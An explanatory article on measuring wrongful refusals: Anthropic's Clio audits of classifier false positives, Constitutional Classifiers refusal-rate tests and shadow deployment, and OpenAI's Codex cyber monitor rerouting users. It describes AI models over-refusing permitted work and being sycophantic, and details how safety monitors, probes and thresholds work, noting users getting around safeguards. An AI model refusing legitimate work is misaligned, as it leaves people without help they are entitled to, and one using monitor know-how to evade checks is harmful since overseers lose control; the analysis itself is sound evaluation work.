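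OpenAI did accept some loss of approval when it released GPT-5, which was less validating than GPT-4o. Some users complained that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The target gave staff a reason to care about return visits, though it doesn't prove that any later launch depended on them.

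In December, Sam Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. GPT-4o's success with users had led engineers to keep training later updates on users' preferences, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article quoted in notes by ziyunli. Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. OpenAI had also disclosed that GPT-5's router, which chooses the model that answers each question, learns continuously from signals including users' preferences and their decisions to switch models.

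Unlike ratings, return visits can reflect the trust that refusals lose among people who never rate anything, but they do not show which refusals were wrong. Suppose that each of the million conversations in the invented example comes from a different user, and that any refusal makes someone 10 percentage points less likely to return the following week. The 5,000 wrongful refusals would lower the overall return rate by 0.05 points, and the 15,000 warranted ones would lower it by 0.15. A team judged on return visits would therefore gain three times as much from eliminating the warranted refusals as from eliminating the wrongful ones.

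## How Anthropic's Clio finds wrongly flagged conversations

Finding out which refusals were wrong requires reading the conversations, but people send a popular chatbot millions of messages every day, too many for any team to read. Many of the messages are also private, and some are distressing. Anthropic's solution is Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", which uses Claude models to read and summarise a large sample of conversations and sort the summaries by topic. In ordinary use, staff see only the topics.

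Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described the system in *Clio* and used it to look for mistakes by Anthropic's safety classifiers. They worked for Anthropic, and outsiders can't check most of their figures because the conversations are private. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026), the company now calls the tool Anthropic Insights, and in 2026 it ran three studies that outside researchers had designed.

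Clio can reveal wrong flags because classifiers tend to repeat their mistakes. One flagged CV could be a fluke, but if a classifier flags CVs much more often than other harmless documents, something about CVs is probably triggering it.

### From conversations to topics

Suppose a nurse asks Claude for help with a job application and pastes in her CV, which includes her name, address and past employers.

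Clio starts by extracting "facets", which are answers to set questions about each conversation. A simple program can work out some of them, such as the number of turns. For others, Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, reads the conversation and answers in at most two sentences, leaving out names and other proper nouns. In the nurse's conversation, the facet for what the user wanted might be "revise a CV for a nursing job".

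Another model then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the nurse's request is close to a plumber's request for help with a CV and far from a question about bathroom cleaners.

Next, an algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters. The analyst chooses how many clusters there should be, a number called *k*. The algorithm places *k* centre points, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its summaries, and repeats until little changes. This process reduces

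total = sum over all summaries of (distance from the summary to the centre of its cluster)²

There can be many thousands of clusters. Anthropic keeps its exact values of *k* secret because they would help abusers work out how much coordinated activity could go unnoticed.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, then names and describes each cluster. It reads 50 summaries from the cluster and 50 from just outside it, so that the name captures what sets the cluster apart. The nurse's cluster might be called "Revise CVs and advise on job applications".

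Claude also arranges the clusters into a hierarchy. It proposes broader categories for groups of about 40 neighbouring clusters, merges duplicates, assigns each cluster to a category, and renames each category to suit its contents. It repeats this until the top level is short enough to read. In one example, it groups 1,000 clusters into 100 categories, and those into 10.

Finally, staff explore the resulting clusters as a map or a tree. They can zoom in on a topic and colour the clusters by any facet, such as language or, in an example from Tamkin and colleagues, "the fraction of refusals".

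The maps also show how much traffic differs between chatbots. Tamkin and colleagues found that building web and mobile apps was the largest category on Claude.ai, at over 10% of conversations. When they ran Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M, the logs from the Arena's site, they found more attempts to test the models' limits, including a large cluster of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. Refusal rates from those logs are therefore weak evidence of how often Claude.ai users get refusals.

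### The privacy layers

Clio has four layers of privacy protection:

1. Haiku leaves private details out of its summaries.
2. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few different accounts.
3. Sonnet leaves private details out of the cluster descriptions.
4. Claude checks the finished descriptions, and Clio removes any cluster that still contains private information.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the layers on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the original conversations contained details that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. That share fell to about 1.5% in the summaries, and the researchers found no such details in the cluster descriptions. A Claude model did this checking as well, though it had classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly.

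Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a test in which researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results of the three outside studies. They could not identify any users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an academic paper, also studies how someone might extract private information from Clio's output.

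### Accuracy and cost

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 chats in 15 languages, spread across 20 known topics. Clio sorted the chats into clusters and matched the clusters to the topics, placing 94% of the chats under the right topic. Random guessing would have placed 5% correctly.

On a similar set of chats about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute some of the drop to overlapping topics and some to Claude's own evasiveness, both when it wrote the chats and when it sorted them. Refusals are most common on topics like these, so Clio is probably less accurate on the conversations that matter most to a study of refusals.

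Human reviewers checked Clio's summaries of 200 real conversations and found 96% accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations with several requests, where the summary left some out. The summary usually kept any harmful requests, so it could omit a harmless question that Claude refused in the same conversation.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, of which $45 pays for Haiku to read and summarise them. A million conversations would cost about $490, somewhat more than Kireyev's method of labelling refusals. Reading every conversation with Sonnet is more expensive, because its price per input token was 12 times Haiku's. Assuming conversations of the same length, scoring 500,000 of them with Sonnet would cost roughly $2,000, which is still little for a company of Anthropic's size.

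### Checking the classifiers by topic

For the classifier audit, Tamkin and colleagues randomly sampled 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from two weeks in the autumn of 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each one a concern score from 1 to 5 for how harmful it seemed. Under its instructions, a chat about favourite books gets a 1, a heated but civil political debate a 2, and an explicit threat of violence a 5.

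Tamkin and colleagues then compared the average concern score of each cluster with its flag rate, the share of its conversations that the safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would mean that flag rates rose in a straight line with concern. Squaring the correlation shows that concern scores account for about half the variation in flag rates between clusters. The clusters that don't fit the pattern are the useful ones:

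| | Low concern scores | High concern scores |
|---|---|---|
| **Many flags** | Probable false positives, such as choosing profile pictures | Agreement, such as "ethically unconstrained" role-play |
| **Few flags** | Agreement, such as legal discussions | Probable misses, such as some requests for explicit content |

They also looked for false positives by clustering only the flagged conversations and picking out clusters with low concern scores. One cluster contained CVs and job applications, which were probably flagged because CVs contain a lot of personal information and Anthropic bans some kinds of tracking and targeting of people. Others contained programming questions about security or networking. According to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the post that announced the system, the classifiers had occasionally mistaken such questions, and questions about web scraping, for hacking attempts.

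The classifiers also flagged conversations about combat statistics in the game Dungeons & Dragons. An invented example in the paper lists a character's armour, weapons and damage, and an advantage against a "chosen target". This could look like preparation for an attack to a system without the context of the game.

Tamkin and colleagues give flag rates for two clusters that the classifiers under-flagged, 60% for one about writing an uncensored novel and 31% for one about unconstrained role-play. They give none for the false-positive clusters, so readers can't tell whether the classifiers flagged one CV in ten or one in a thousand. Anthropic wrote that highlighting the errors helped its systems flag only real violations, but it did not report how much the flag rates fell.

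The nurse's cluster, which is about CVs, shows how an analyst could use the method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifiers flag 10,000 of the 500,000 conversations (2%) and that 2,500 of those flags are wrong. The CV cluster has 4,000 conversations, and the classifiers flagged 320 of them. Its flag rate of 8% is four times the average, but its average concern score is only 1.1. The analyst reads 50 of the flagged conversations and finds 48 ordinary CVs, which suggests that about 307 of the 320 flags are wrong. The cluster contains less than 1% of the traffic but about 12% of the wrong flags, and those flags probably have the same cause. Anthropic could add harmless CVs to the classifier's training data and then check whether the cluster's flag rate falls.

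The analyst would have learned much less from a random sample of flags. A sample of 200 would include about six wrongly flagged CVs, mixed in with about 44 other false positives.

### What cluster averages hide

Suppose a cluster of 1,000 programming questions includes 50 from people trying to break into someone else's network, each scored 5, and 950 from students and engineers, each scored 1. The average score is 1.2. If the classifiers flag 50 of them, the flag rate is 5%. Both figures are the same whether the classifiers flag the 50 intruders or 50 students.

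Comparing averages would therefore make a classifier that worked perfectly on this cluster look too strict. Clustering only the flagged conversations avoids this, because their average score would be 5 if the classifiers caught the intruders and 1 if they flagged the students.

The correlation of 0.71 is also between averages, which usually agree more closely than individual judgements because errors on single conversations partly cancel out. The classifiers and the concern scores may have agreed less well about any one user.

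Tamkin and colleagues left clusters with an average score below 1.75 off their published chart to keep it readable. The hypothetical nurse cluster would not have appeared, nor would any real topic that the scoring model rated almost entirely harmless. Profile pictures do appear, so their average was presumably at least 1.75, which is surprisingly high for such a harmless subject.

### Whether the concern score is right

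Tamkin and colleagues treat a model's concern score as the correct answer when they judge the classifiers. To check it, they had people score 200 conversations too, and the two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.84. However, half of the 200 were a random sample and half were conversations that Anthropic's safety tools had already flagged, and a mixture of ordinary and suspicious chats is fairly easy to rank. Separating harmful flagged conversations from harmless ones is harder, and the 0.84 doesn't show how well the model did that.

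Sonnet also scored how concerning a conversation was "from a safety perspective", not whether it broke Anthropic's Usage Policy. In 2024, that policy banned political campaigning, and Anthropic removed accounts that used Claude to write campaign material. A polite email asking for campaign donations would probably get a 1 or a 2, so if the classifiers rightly flagged many of these emails, the audit would list them as false positives. Conversely, a violent novel that the policy allows could get a high score. Pasch's use of OpenAI's moderation tool had the same weakness.

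The audit can only find mistakes on which the classifiers and the scoring model disagree. If both react to the words "dangerous gas", questions about which bathroom cleaners not to mix will have a high flag rate and a high concern score, and the cluster will appear to be correctly flagged.

Anthropic's 2026 guidance for researchers warns that Claude tends to name a problem when asked to characterise a conversation, even if the problem is minor, and that cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". Ordinary legal guidance, for example, may be described as "uncredentialed legal advice". If Sonnet had the same tendency in 2024, it would have scored some harmless conversations too high, so the flags on them would have seemed justified and the audit would have missed some false positives.

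Tamkin and colleagues call Clio's output preliminary, recommend further validation before anyone bases a decision on it, and write that Anthropic does not automatically punish users because of a cluster. They also note that Clio can't prove a problem is absent.

### Flags and refusals

A flag isn't necessarily a refusal. Anthropic uses its classifiers to detect harmful conversations, block them and take action against accounts, but Tamkin and colleagues do not report how often a flag led to a block or account action. The nurse may have received good advice on her CV without learning that a classifier had flagged the conversation. The audit's count of wrong flags therefore doesn't measure refusal cost. But even a flag she doesn't know about can matter to her, because authorised staff may read flagged conversations.

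Claude can also refuse a request that no classifier flagged. To find those refusals, analysts have to ask a different question about each conversation, such as whether the assistant declined, and compare the answers by topic.

Willison (2024), in *Clio*, transcribed part of a video interview in which a member of Anthropic's team explained that staff could look at clusters with high refusal or flag rates, decide that a topic was "clearly an over-refusal", and add training examples on that topic to make Claude refuse less. The speaker stressed that Anthropic did not train on users' conversations for this. Instead, it hired people to write new ones on the same topics and generated others with a model.

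Anthropic did not publish refusal rates by cluster with the paper, so the remark shows how staff could use Clio but not how many wrongful refusals they found or fixed. With this approach, Anthropic's staff decide whether a refusal was wrong, rather than the disappointed user, as with thumbs ratings.

Clio finds wrongful refusals best when they are concentrated in a few topics. Suppose it sorts the invented product's million conversations into 1,000 clusters of 1,000 each. If the 5,000 wrongful refusals are spread evenly, each cluster has five, too few to stand out. If half of them fall into ten clusters, each of those has 250, and a refusal rate of at least 25% is easy to notice. Fixing those ten topics would remove 2,500 wrongful refusals, but the other 2,500 would stay hidden, at about 2.5 in each remaining cluster.

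A high refusal rate can also be correct, for example in a cluster of requests for help with weapons. The cluster's name may be enough to identify such cases, but it helps less with a topic like network security, where some people are testing their own systems and others are attacking someone else's. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't establish what a user really intends.

Clio could also miss watered-down answers like GPT-5.2 Instant's reply about archery if analysts asked only whether the assistant refused.

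### Who is missing from the results

The published analysis covers only individuals on Claude.ai's free and Pro plans, not Team, Enterprise or API users. It therefore omits some of the people whom a wrong flag harms most, such as security engineers whose employers pay for access. Anthropic also ran Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations but did not publish the results.

In ordinary runs, Clio also misses rare topics because it drops clusters with too few users. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it isn't useful for finding rare behaviour. A few dozen patients with an unusual disease might get refusals every time they ask about their medicine without their conversations ever forming a separate cluster.

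Clio also places each conversation in a single cluster. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations in May 2026 covered several topics. If someone spends an hour planning a house move and asks one question about cleaning products, Clio will probably file the conversation under moving house and count a refusal of that question under that topic instead of cleaning products.

Anthropic removes some of these limits when it uses Clio for safety work, which includes improving its classifiers. These runs omit the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and the results can be traced to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff may see the results. Anthropic's help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* calls this "a different version of Clio".

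The change makes the audit more useful, because staff can see small clusters and open examples to check whether a flag was wrong. It also weakens the privacy of the people the audit is supposed to help. Staff might read the nurse's CV to confirm that a classifier mistook it for something harmful. Anthropic could reduce this loss of privacy by asking a few users for permission, or by writing its own CVs to test the classifier.

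### Later studies with the same tool

Anthropic has since used Clio to study how Claude responds to particular kinds of request. In 2025, it reported that Claude resisted users' requests in fewer than 10% of coaching and counselling conversations, typically for safety reasons, such as when someone wanted dangerous weight-loss advice. This figure includes warranted refusals, and the study's description of the reasons doesn't establish that Claude applied them correctly.

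A 2026 study of people who asked Claude for personal guidance comes closer to the loop the team member described to interviewers, although it concerns sycophancy. Anthropic produced training data on such guidance for Claude Opus 4.7 and found that the new model was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships. An equivalent study of refusals would measure how often Claude wrongly refused questions on a topic before and after training on new examples.

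The three outside studies of 2026 each covered about 250,000 conversations. In early results summarised by Anthropic, University of Oxford researchers found that people tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. This fits with the retries in Kireyev's logs, but the result combines refusals with disagreements. It also doesn't show whether users object because Claude refused or Claude refuses because users keep pressing for something harmful.

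*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), another of the studies, found that users tried to recover in 78.7% of the conversations that contained friction, with varying success. Friction includes misunderstandings as well as anything Claude declines to do, so the figure isn't a retry rate for refusals. Anthropic also withheld the results describing how users got around its safeguards, so the released data omits some of the successful workarounds people used after a refusal.

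The outside studies also showed that a badly worded question can easily distort the results. Anthropic explains that if researchers ask Claude to criticise every conversation, it will find a fault in each one, however small. A question such as "How was the assistant too cautious?" would therefore produce evidence of over-refusal even where Claude had answered everything. Anthropic advises researchers to include a "nothing notable" option, and to count behaviour with fixed categories because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. It also warns that the 2024 accuracy figures apply to topics and not to judgements of Claude's behaviour, which would include whether it refused wrongly.

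Anthropic's teams spend weeks refining their questions. The outside researchers had to test theirs on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models, where they could compare Claude's answers with the original text. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's own traffic, and Anthropic removed one question's results from the Oxford study because it suspected the wording had caused this kind of error. These errors are hard to catch in ordinary runs because the privacy rules don't allow anyone to open the conversations and check.

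## How Constitutional Classifiers were tested for added refusals on live traffic

Clio finds a classifier's mistakes after they happen, but a developer also needs to know how many extra refusals to expect before switching a new classifier on. Anthropic has published two estimates for its Constitutional Classifiers, which block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In early 2025, it reported that they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. A year later, it reported that a newer version flagged 0.05% of traffic, and called this an 87% drop. The first figure measures added refusals and the second measures flagged traffic, and neither shows how many harmless requests the classifiers blocked.

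### Written rules and synthetic examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds the system. Staff write a list of allowed and prohibited content, called a constitution (a different document from *Claude's Constitution*). The list for chemical weapons prohibits help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals but allows explanations of household chemicals and common cleaning products, so a question about which bathroom cleaners not to mix should get through. A language model then writes requests and responses that fit each category, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on these synthetic examples. One classifier reads the user's message, and another reads the response as Claude writes it and can stop it partway.

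The training data also includes harmless text from contractors, but no conversations from Claude's users. Tests on real traffic matter because users send kinds of messages that neither the language model nor the contractors wrote.

Anthropic built the first version to be as hard to get around as possible, and it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Sharma and colleagues then expanded the list of harmless subjects and adjusted the thresholds, the scores above which the classifiers block something. In early experiments, they also found that they could reduce false positives by noting which harmless subjects a classifier refused too often, adding those to the list and retraining the classifier. With the improved method, a version covering the same range of weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic.

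### The test on 5,000 conversations

The 0.38 figure comes from a narrower version of the classifiers that covered only chemical weapons and guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sharma and colleagues compared the refusal rate with and without the classifiers on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations from Free and Pro users. Because they used a sample, the test didn't block anyone.

The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, which is 19 conversations out of 5,000. In its announcement post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic called the rise "not statistically significant" and described it as a 0.38% increase, which readers could mistake for a relative change. If Claude had been refusing 1.5% of conversations, a relative increase of 0.38% would bring the rate to 1.506%, while a rise of 0.38 points would bring it to 1.88%.

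The size of the rise in refusals depended partly on choices Sharma and colleagues made. They set the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible while staying within fixed limits on false positives. One limit allowed an increase of up to 0.5 points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs.

### What "not significant" can hide

A result is not statistically significant if chance alone could plausibly have produced it. That can happen because the classifiers add no refusals, or because the test was too small to detect the ones they add. A common rule of thumb gives the size a test needs:

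n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of conversations in each group, p is the baseline refusal rate without the classifiers, and d is the rise to detect. A test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no rise. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance.

Detecting a 0.38-point rise from a baseline refusal rate of 1.5% requires about 16,400 conversations in each group (16 × 0.015 × 0.985 / 0.0038²), and Anthropic had 5,000.

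The 1.5% is an assumption, because Sharma and colleagues show the baseline and its margin of error only as a bar in a chart. The chart's scale goes up to 3%, so the baseline was probably no higher than about 2.6%. It was probably no lower than about 0.8%, because below that an ordinary test comparing two separate samples would have found the rise significant. The table repeats the calculation across this range.

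| Assumed baseline | Conversations needed per group | Smallest rise that 5,000 per group would reliably detect | 95% confidence interval for the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 8,800 | 0.50 points | −0.01 to 0.77 points |
| 1.5% | 16,400 | 0.69 points | −0.13 to 0.89 points |
| 2.6% | 28,100 | 0.90 points | −0.27 to 1.03 points |

The sample was too small in every row. If the classifiers really added 0.38 percentage points to the 1.5% baseline refusal rate, as they seemed to, Anthropic's test would have found a statistically significant increase only about one time in three.

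For the invented product with a million conversations, a rise of 0.38 points would add 3,800 refusals to the existing 20,000. A rise of 0.89 points, the upper end of the interval, would add 8,900. If most of the 3,800 were wrong, they could increase the product's 5,000 wrongful refusals by more than half.

These calculations treat the conversations with and without classifiers as two separate groups, but they were probably the same 5,000 conversations. If Claude's responses were also the same in both runs, the classifiers could only add refusals, so the 19 extra refusals would all be conversations they blocked. The only uncertainty from chance would be that a different sample of 5,000 conversations might have contained slightly more or fewer of these. Under these assumptions, the 95% interval for the rise is roughly 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, which excludes zero.

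Anthropic calculated a separate margin of error for each refusal rate, which ignores this pairing. If it judged significance by comparing those margins, it used a weaker test than the data allowed. This objection does not hold if the researchers generated new responses for each run, because Claude sometimes refuses and sometimes answers the same request.

### Refusals in chemistry conversations

An average over all users is a poor measure of the effect on the people whom a chemical-weapons classifier is most likely to block, so Sharma and colleagues also tested 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry. Claude refused 3.6% of them by itself, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4% that it had answered, nearly doubling the refusals. This increase was about nine times the one on general traffic. The effect was clear even though the sample was only a fifth the size of the general one, because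 the researchers tested a topic where they expected added refusals.

*Constitutional Classifiers* describes the chemistry questions as benign, but a model selected them by judging whether the user wanted information about chemistry, not whether the request was harmless. A few of the blocks may therefore have been warranted.

Sharma and colleagues also ran the classifiers on exam questions, which are harmless by design. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Sharma and colleagues attribute the mistakes to the classifiers' limited understanding of advanced chemistry, and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of them. Working chemists don't usually type exam questions into Claude, so the rate at which they were wrongly blocked could be well below 26%,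 though it was still likely to be far above the 0.38% measured on live traffic.

The chemistry result also suggests that some of the added refusals were unrelated to chemistry. If the classifiers blocked 3.4% of chemistry conversations and nothing else, chemistry would have to make up 11% of Claude.ai traffic to produce a rise of 0.38 points. In Clio's 2024 analysis, the largest category, building web and mobile apps, was a little over 10%. This is a rough check because WildChat's users differ from Claude's. The other refusals may have occurred because Anthropic also trained the classifiers to block attempts to set up a code or cipher on any subject, since people can use codes to hide a harmful request.

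### The false positives reported for Claude 4 models

Anthropic deployed classifiers of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It warned at the time that the new protections might occasionally affect legitimate queries, and acknowledged in the accompanying report that the first implementation "will almost certainly not be perfect". It also gave some users access to models without these restrictions, so they avoid the resulting refusals.

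When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, it reported that it had cut false positives by a factor of ten since first describing the classifiers and by a factor of two since Opus 4. These claims imply a fivefold cut between February and May. Anthropic did not publish any rates alongside these figures or explain how it decided which flags were false.

The announcement also described a way to make false positives less disruptive. If a classifier interrupted a conversation, the user could continue it with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that Anthropic considered less risky. On its help page *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, Anthropic told blocked users that the filters might sometimes flag normal content by mistake.

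### How the shadow deployment worked

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested the next version on Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They used a shadow deployment, which works like this:

1. Someone sends Claude a message, and Claude starts to answer as usual.
2. As Claude writes, a probe scores the exchange. The probe is a very cheap calculation on the numbers that the model already produces internally while generating text.
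3. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the message and the response together. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 55% for the probe and 45% for the classifier.
4. If the combined score is also too high, the system records a flag. A live system would stop the response at this point, but in a shadow deployment the user gets the rest of it and never learns about the flag.
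5. At the end of the month, the researchers divide the number of flags by the number of queries.

The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. If every suspicious score from the probe had led to a refusal, users would have had about 5.5% of their queries refused.

Shadow deployment suits rare events because a developer can count the flags directly, without a second group. An A/B test with a baseline of 1.5% would need about 950,000 conversations in each group to detect a rise of 0.05 percentage points. A shadow deployment still needs a large sample, since 5,000 conversations, the size of the 2025 sample, would contain only two or three flags at that rate. The researchers don't report how many queries they tested, but a month of traffic on a popular model would make sampling error a minor concern.

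The flag rate might have been different if the classifier had been blocking exchanges. A blocked user might rephrase the question and trigger the classifier again, raising the rate. The rate could also be lower, because a blocked user might give up, while a conversation that continues after a shadow flag may collect several more. Sonnet 4.5 already had live classifiers during the test, and Cunningham and colleagues don't explain how they counted exchanges that those classifiers cut short.

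Anthropic's descriptions of the test also differ. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's post about the paper, refers to "one month of deployment" without mentioning that the classifiers were in shadow mode. A chart in an appendix to the paper lists the refusal rates for this system and three others as coming from the first week after deployment, so it is unclear whether the 0.05% describes the shadow month, a live week, or both.

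### Why 0.38 and 0.05 are different quantities

| | Test published in 2025 | Test published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Refusals added to those Claude made by itself | All flags, even if Claude would have refused anyway |
| Unit | Conversations | Queries |
| Prohibited content | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Traffic | 5,000 conversations from Free and Pro users | A month of traffic on Sonnet 4.5 |

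Some of these differences make the newer system look worse than it is. If Claude declines a request for a nerve agent and the classifier also flags it, the flag counts towards the 0.05% even though it adds no refusal. In the chemistry test, the classifiers blocked 3.4% of conversations that Claude had answered. Their flag rate could have been anywhere from 3.4% to 7%, depending on how many of Claude's own refusals they also flagged. The newer system also screened for more subjects.

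The change of unit, by contrast, makes the rate look lower, because a conversation with eight queries gives the classifier eight chances to flag something. If flags were spread at random, a system that flagged 0.05% of queries would interrupt about 0.4% of such conversations, slightly more than the 2025 figure of 0.38 points. Real flags probably cluster in a few conversations, so the true figure would be lower, but the change of unit alone could account for much of the drop.

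Cunningham and colleagues provide a better comparison in the same paper. They rebuilt the older design, with its separate classifiers for messages and responses, and report its refusal rate on production traffic alongside the rates of three newer systems:

| System | Refusal rate on production traffic | Computing cost compared with the older design |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 100% |
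| One classifier reading message and response together | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed (final system) | 0.050% | 3.5% |

On these figures, the final system refused about a third less often than the older design, not 87% less. It also refused more often than the two systems developed in between. Anthropic accepted those extra refusals because the final system was much cheaper to run and the hardest to break in its tests. The comparison with the older design is imperfect, because that design guarded a different model in the attack tests and may have done so on live traffic too.

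The table may also explain the claims about false positives from 2025. A tenth of 0.38% is 0.038%, the rate of the single classifier. The fall from 0.073% to 0.038% is a factor of 1.9, close to the halving that Anthropic reported between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that Anthropic's "false positives" were all refusals on production traffic, whether right or wrong. If so, the tenfold cut also compared added refusals in 2025 with refusals as a share of all traffic later.

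If both drops were measured from the same starting point, the 87% drop that Anthropic announced in January 2026 would be slightly smaller than the tenfold (90%) drop it announced the previous September, and the refusal rate would have risen after the launch of Sonnet 4.5.

A United Nations University blog post also confuses these rates. It calls the 0.38% a false-positive rate and concludes that the old classifiers wrongly flagged about one in 260 legitimate queries. The original test counted conversations, not queries, and Sharma and colleagues did not report how many of the 19 extra refusals were of legitimate requests.

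### What an audit of the flags would add

In its post on the newer system, Anthropic described the 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries". In the paper, it is the share of all production queries that were flagged, and Cunningham and colleagues do not report checking whether those queries were harmless. The 500 flags in a million queries could have come mostly from chemistry students, mostly from people trying to make weapons, or from any mix of the two.

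An audit would settle this with little effort. If reviewers read 200 randomly chosen flags and found that 120 were harmless, they could estimate that 60% of flags are wrong, give or take 7 points, and that the classifiers would block about 300 harmless queries per million. If they found only 20, the estimate would be about 50 per million. The flag rate is 0.05% in both cases, but the classifiers would block six times as many harmless queries in the first. Grouping the flags by topic, as Clio does, could also show which subjects cause the mistakes.

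Shadow deployment makes such an audit more informative because Claude finishes every answer, so reviewers can read exactly what a block would have withheld. The user would have lost nothing if Claude declined the request itself, but a lot if it wrote three pages of useful help with a lab report. In a live deployment, the classifier stops the response, and reviewers have to guess what the rest would have contained.

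An audit could also reveal differences that the overall flag rate doesn't show. When Cunningham and colleagues adjusted the probe and the external classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, though they don't report how many more. A developer that compared only the overall rates would have judged the two equal, even though the probe would have been worse for scientists. The probe has just over half the weight in the final system's decisions.

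Reviewers would still have to judge how much harm each wrong flag does. A student who continues the conversation with Sonnet 4 may lose a minute, while a company whose software sends thousands of requests overnight may find the job unfinished in the morning. A low rate of wrong flags in one system also doesn't guarantee a low rate in the next, as the many false positives at the launch of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 showed.

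## How GPT-5.3-Codex users were wrongly rerouted to a weaker model

In February 2026, some users of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, got answers from a weaker model than the one they had selected. They were not notified, whereas users can see when a classifier cuts off one of Claude's answers. The Codex users noticed that the program had become slower and its answers different, and at least one found the reason in its logs.

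OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, called it a solid advance over rival systems at coding. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, the level its safety rules use for models that could automate attacks on fairly well-defended targets or find and exploit serious vulnerabilities at scale. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable but could not rule it out, so it added safeguards, including a monitor that sent some suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2.

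### How the monitor chose whom to reroute

The monitor works in two stages, like the probe and classifier that Anthropic tested on Sonnet 4.5. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a second model rates the content's risk. Low-risk security work should pass. The second model should flag harmful acts such as stealing passwords, and also high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as scanning large numbers of systems for weaknesses.

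OpenAI tested the second model on examples that cybersecurity experts had labelled by hand. It caught 77.8% of the prompts it should have flagged, but only 37.1% of its flags on prompts were correct. For responses, the figures were 88.8% and 24.1%, so about three flags in four were wrong. OpenAI had filled the test with hard cases, including borderline ones and attacks that an earlier monitor had missed. Ordinary traffic has easier cases, which should raise the share of correct flags, but far fewer attackers, which should lower it. The system card gives no equivalent figure for live traffic.

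OpenAI accepted the errors to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible, and wrote that its safeguards would sometimes block low-risk work by accident. It also pointed out that false positives can reduce safety, because they give reviewers more to read and can delay them in finding a real attacker.

How much users were affected depended on what OpenAI did with the flags. It counted strikes against each account and could restrict the whole account, a method it called "relatively coarse-grained". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programmer sends 500 requests in a week and the monitor wrongly flags three of them, the third being the 20th request. If OpenAI reroutes only flagged requests, the weaker model answers three. If the third strike restricts the account for the rest of the week, the weaker model also answers the remaining 480. The monitor makes the same three mistakes in both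 cases, so its flag rate doesn't reflect the difference.

### What users noticed

On launch day, a programmer wrote in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that the new model seemed about three times slower than its predecessor, and guessed that too many people were using it. That may have been the cause, but rerouting also makes Codex feel slow.

A week later, a subscriber to OpenAI's Pro plan reported in *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the technology forum Hacker News, that Codex had worked normally in the morning but suddenly became much slower and felt very different in the afternoon. The subscriber switched on detailed logging and found that a December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 had produced a response. Someone in the thread, apparently the same person, later wrote that the rerouting had returned even though they had verified their identity with OpenAI.

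The post does not describe the subscriber's work, so it shows that the switch happened but not that it was a mistake. In a comment under another Hacker News post, usefulposter blamed a bug that had led OpenAI to wrongly flag some users for cyber abuse, and said OpenAI had apparently fixed it. The commenter gave no source.

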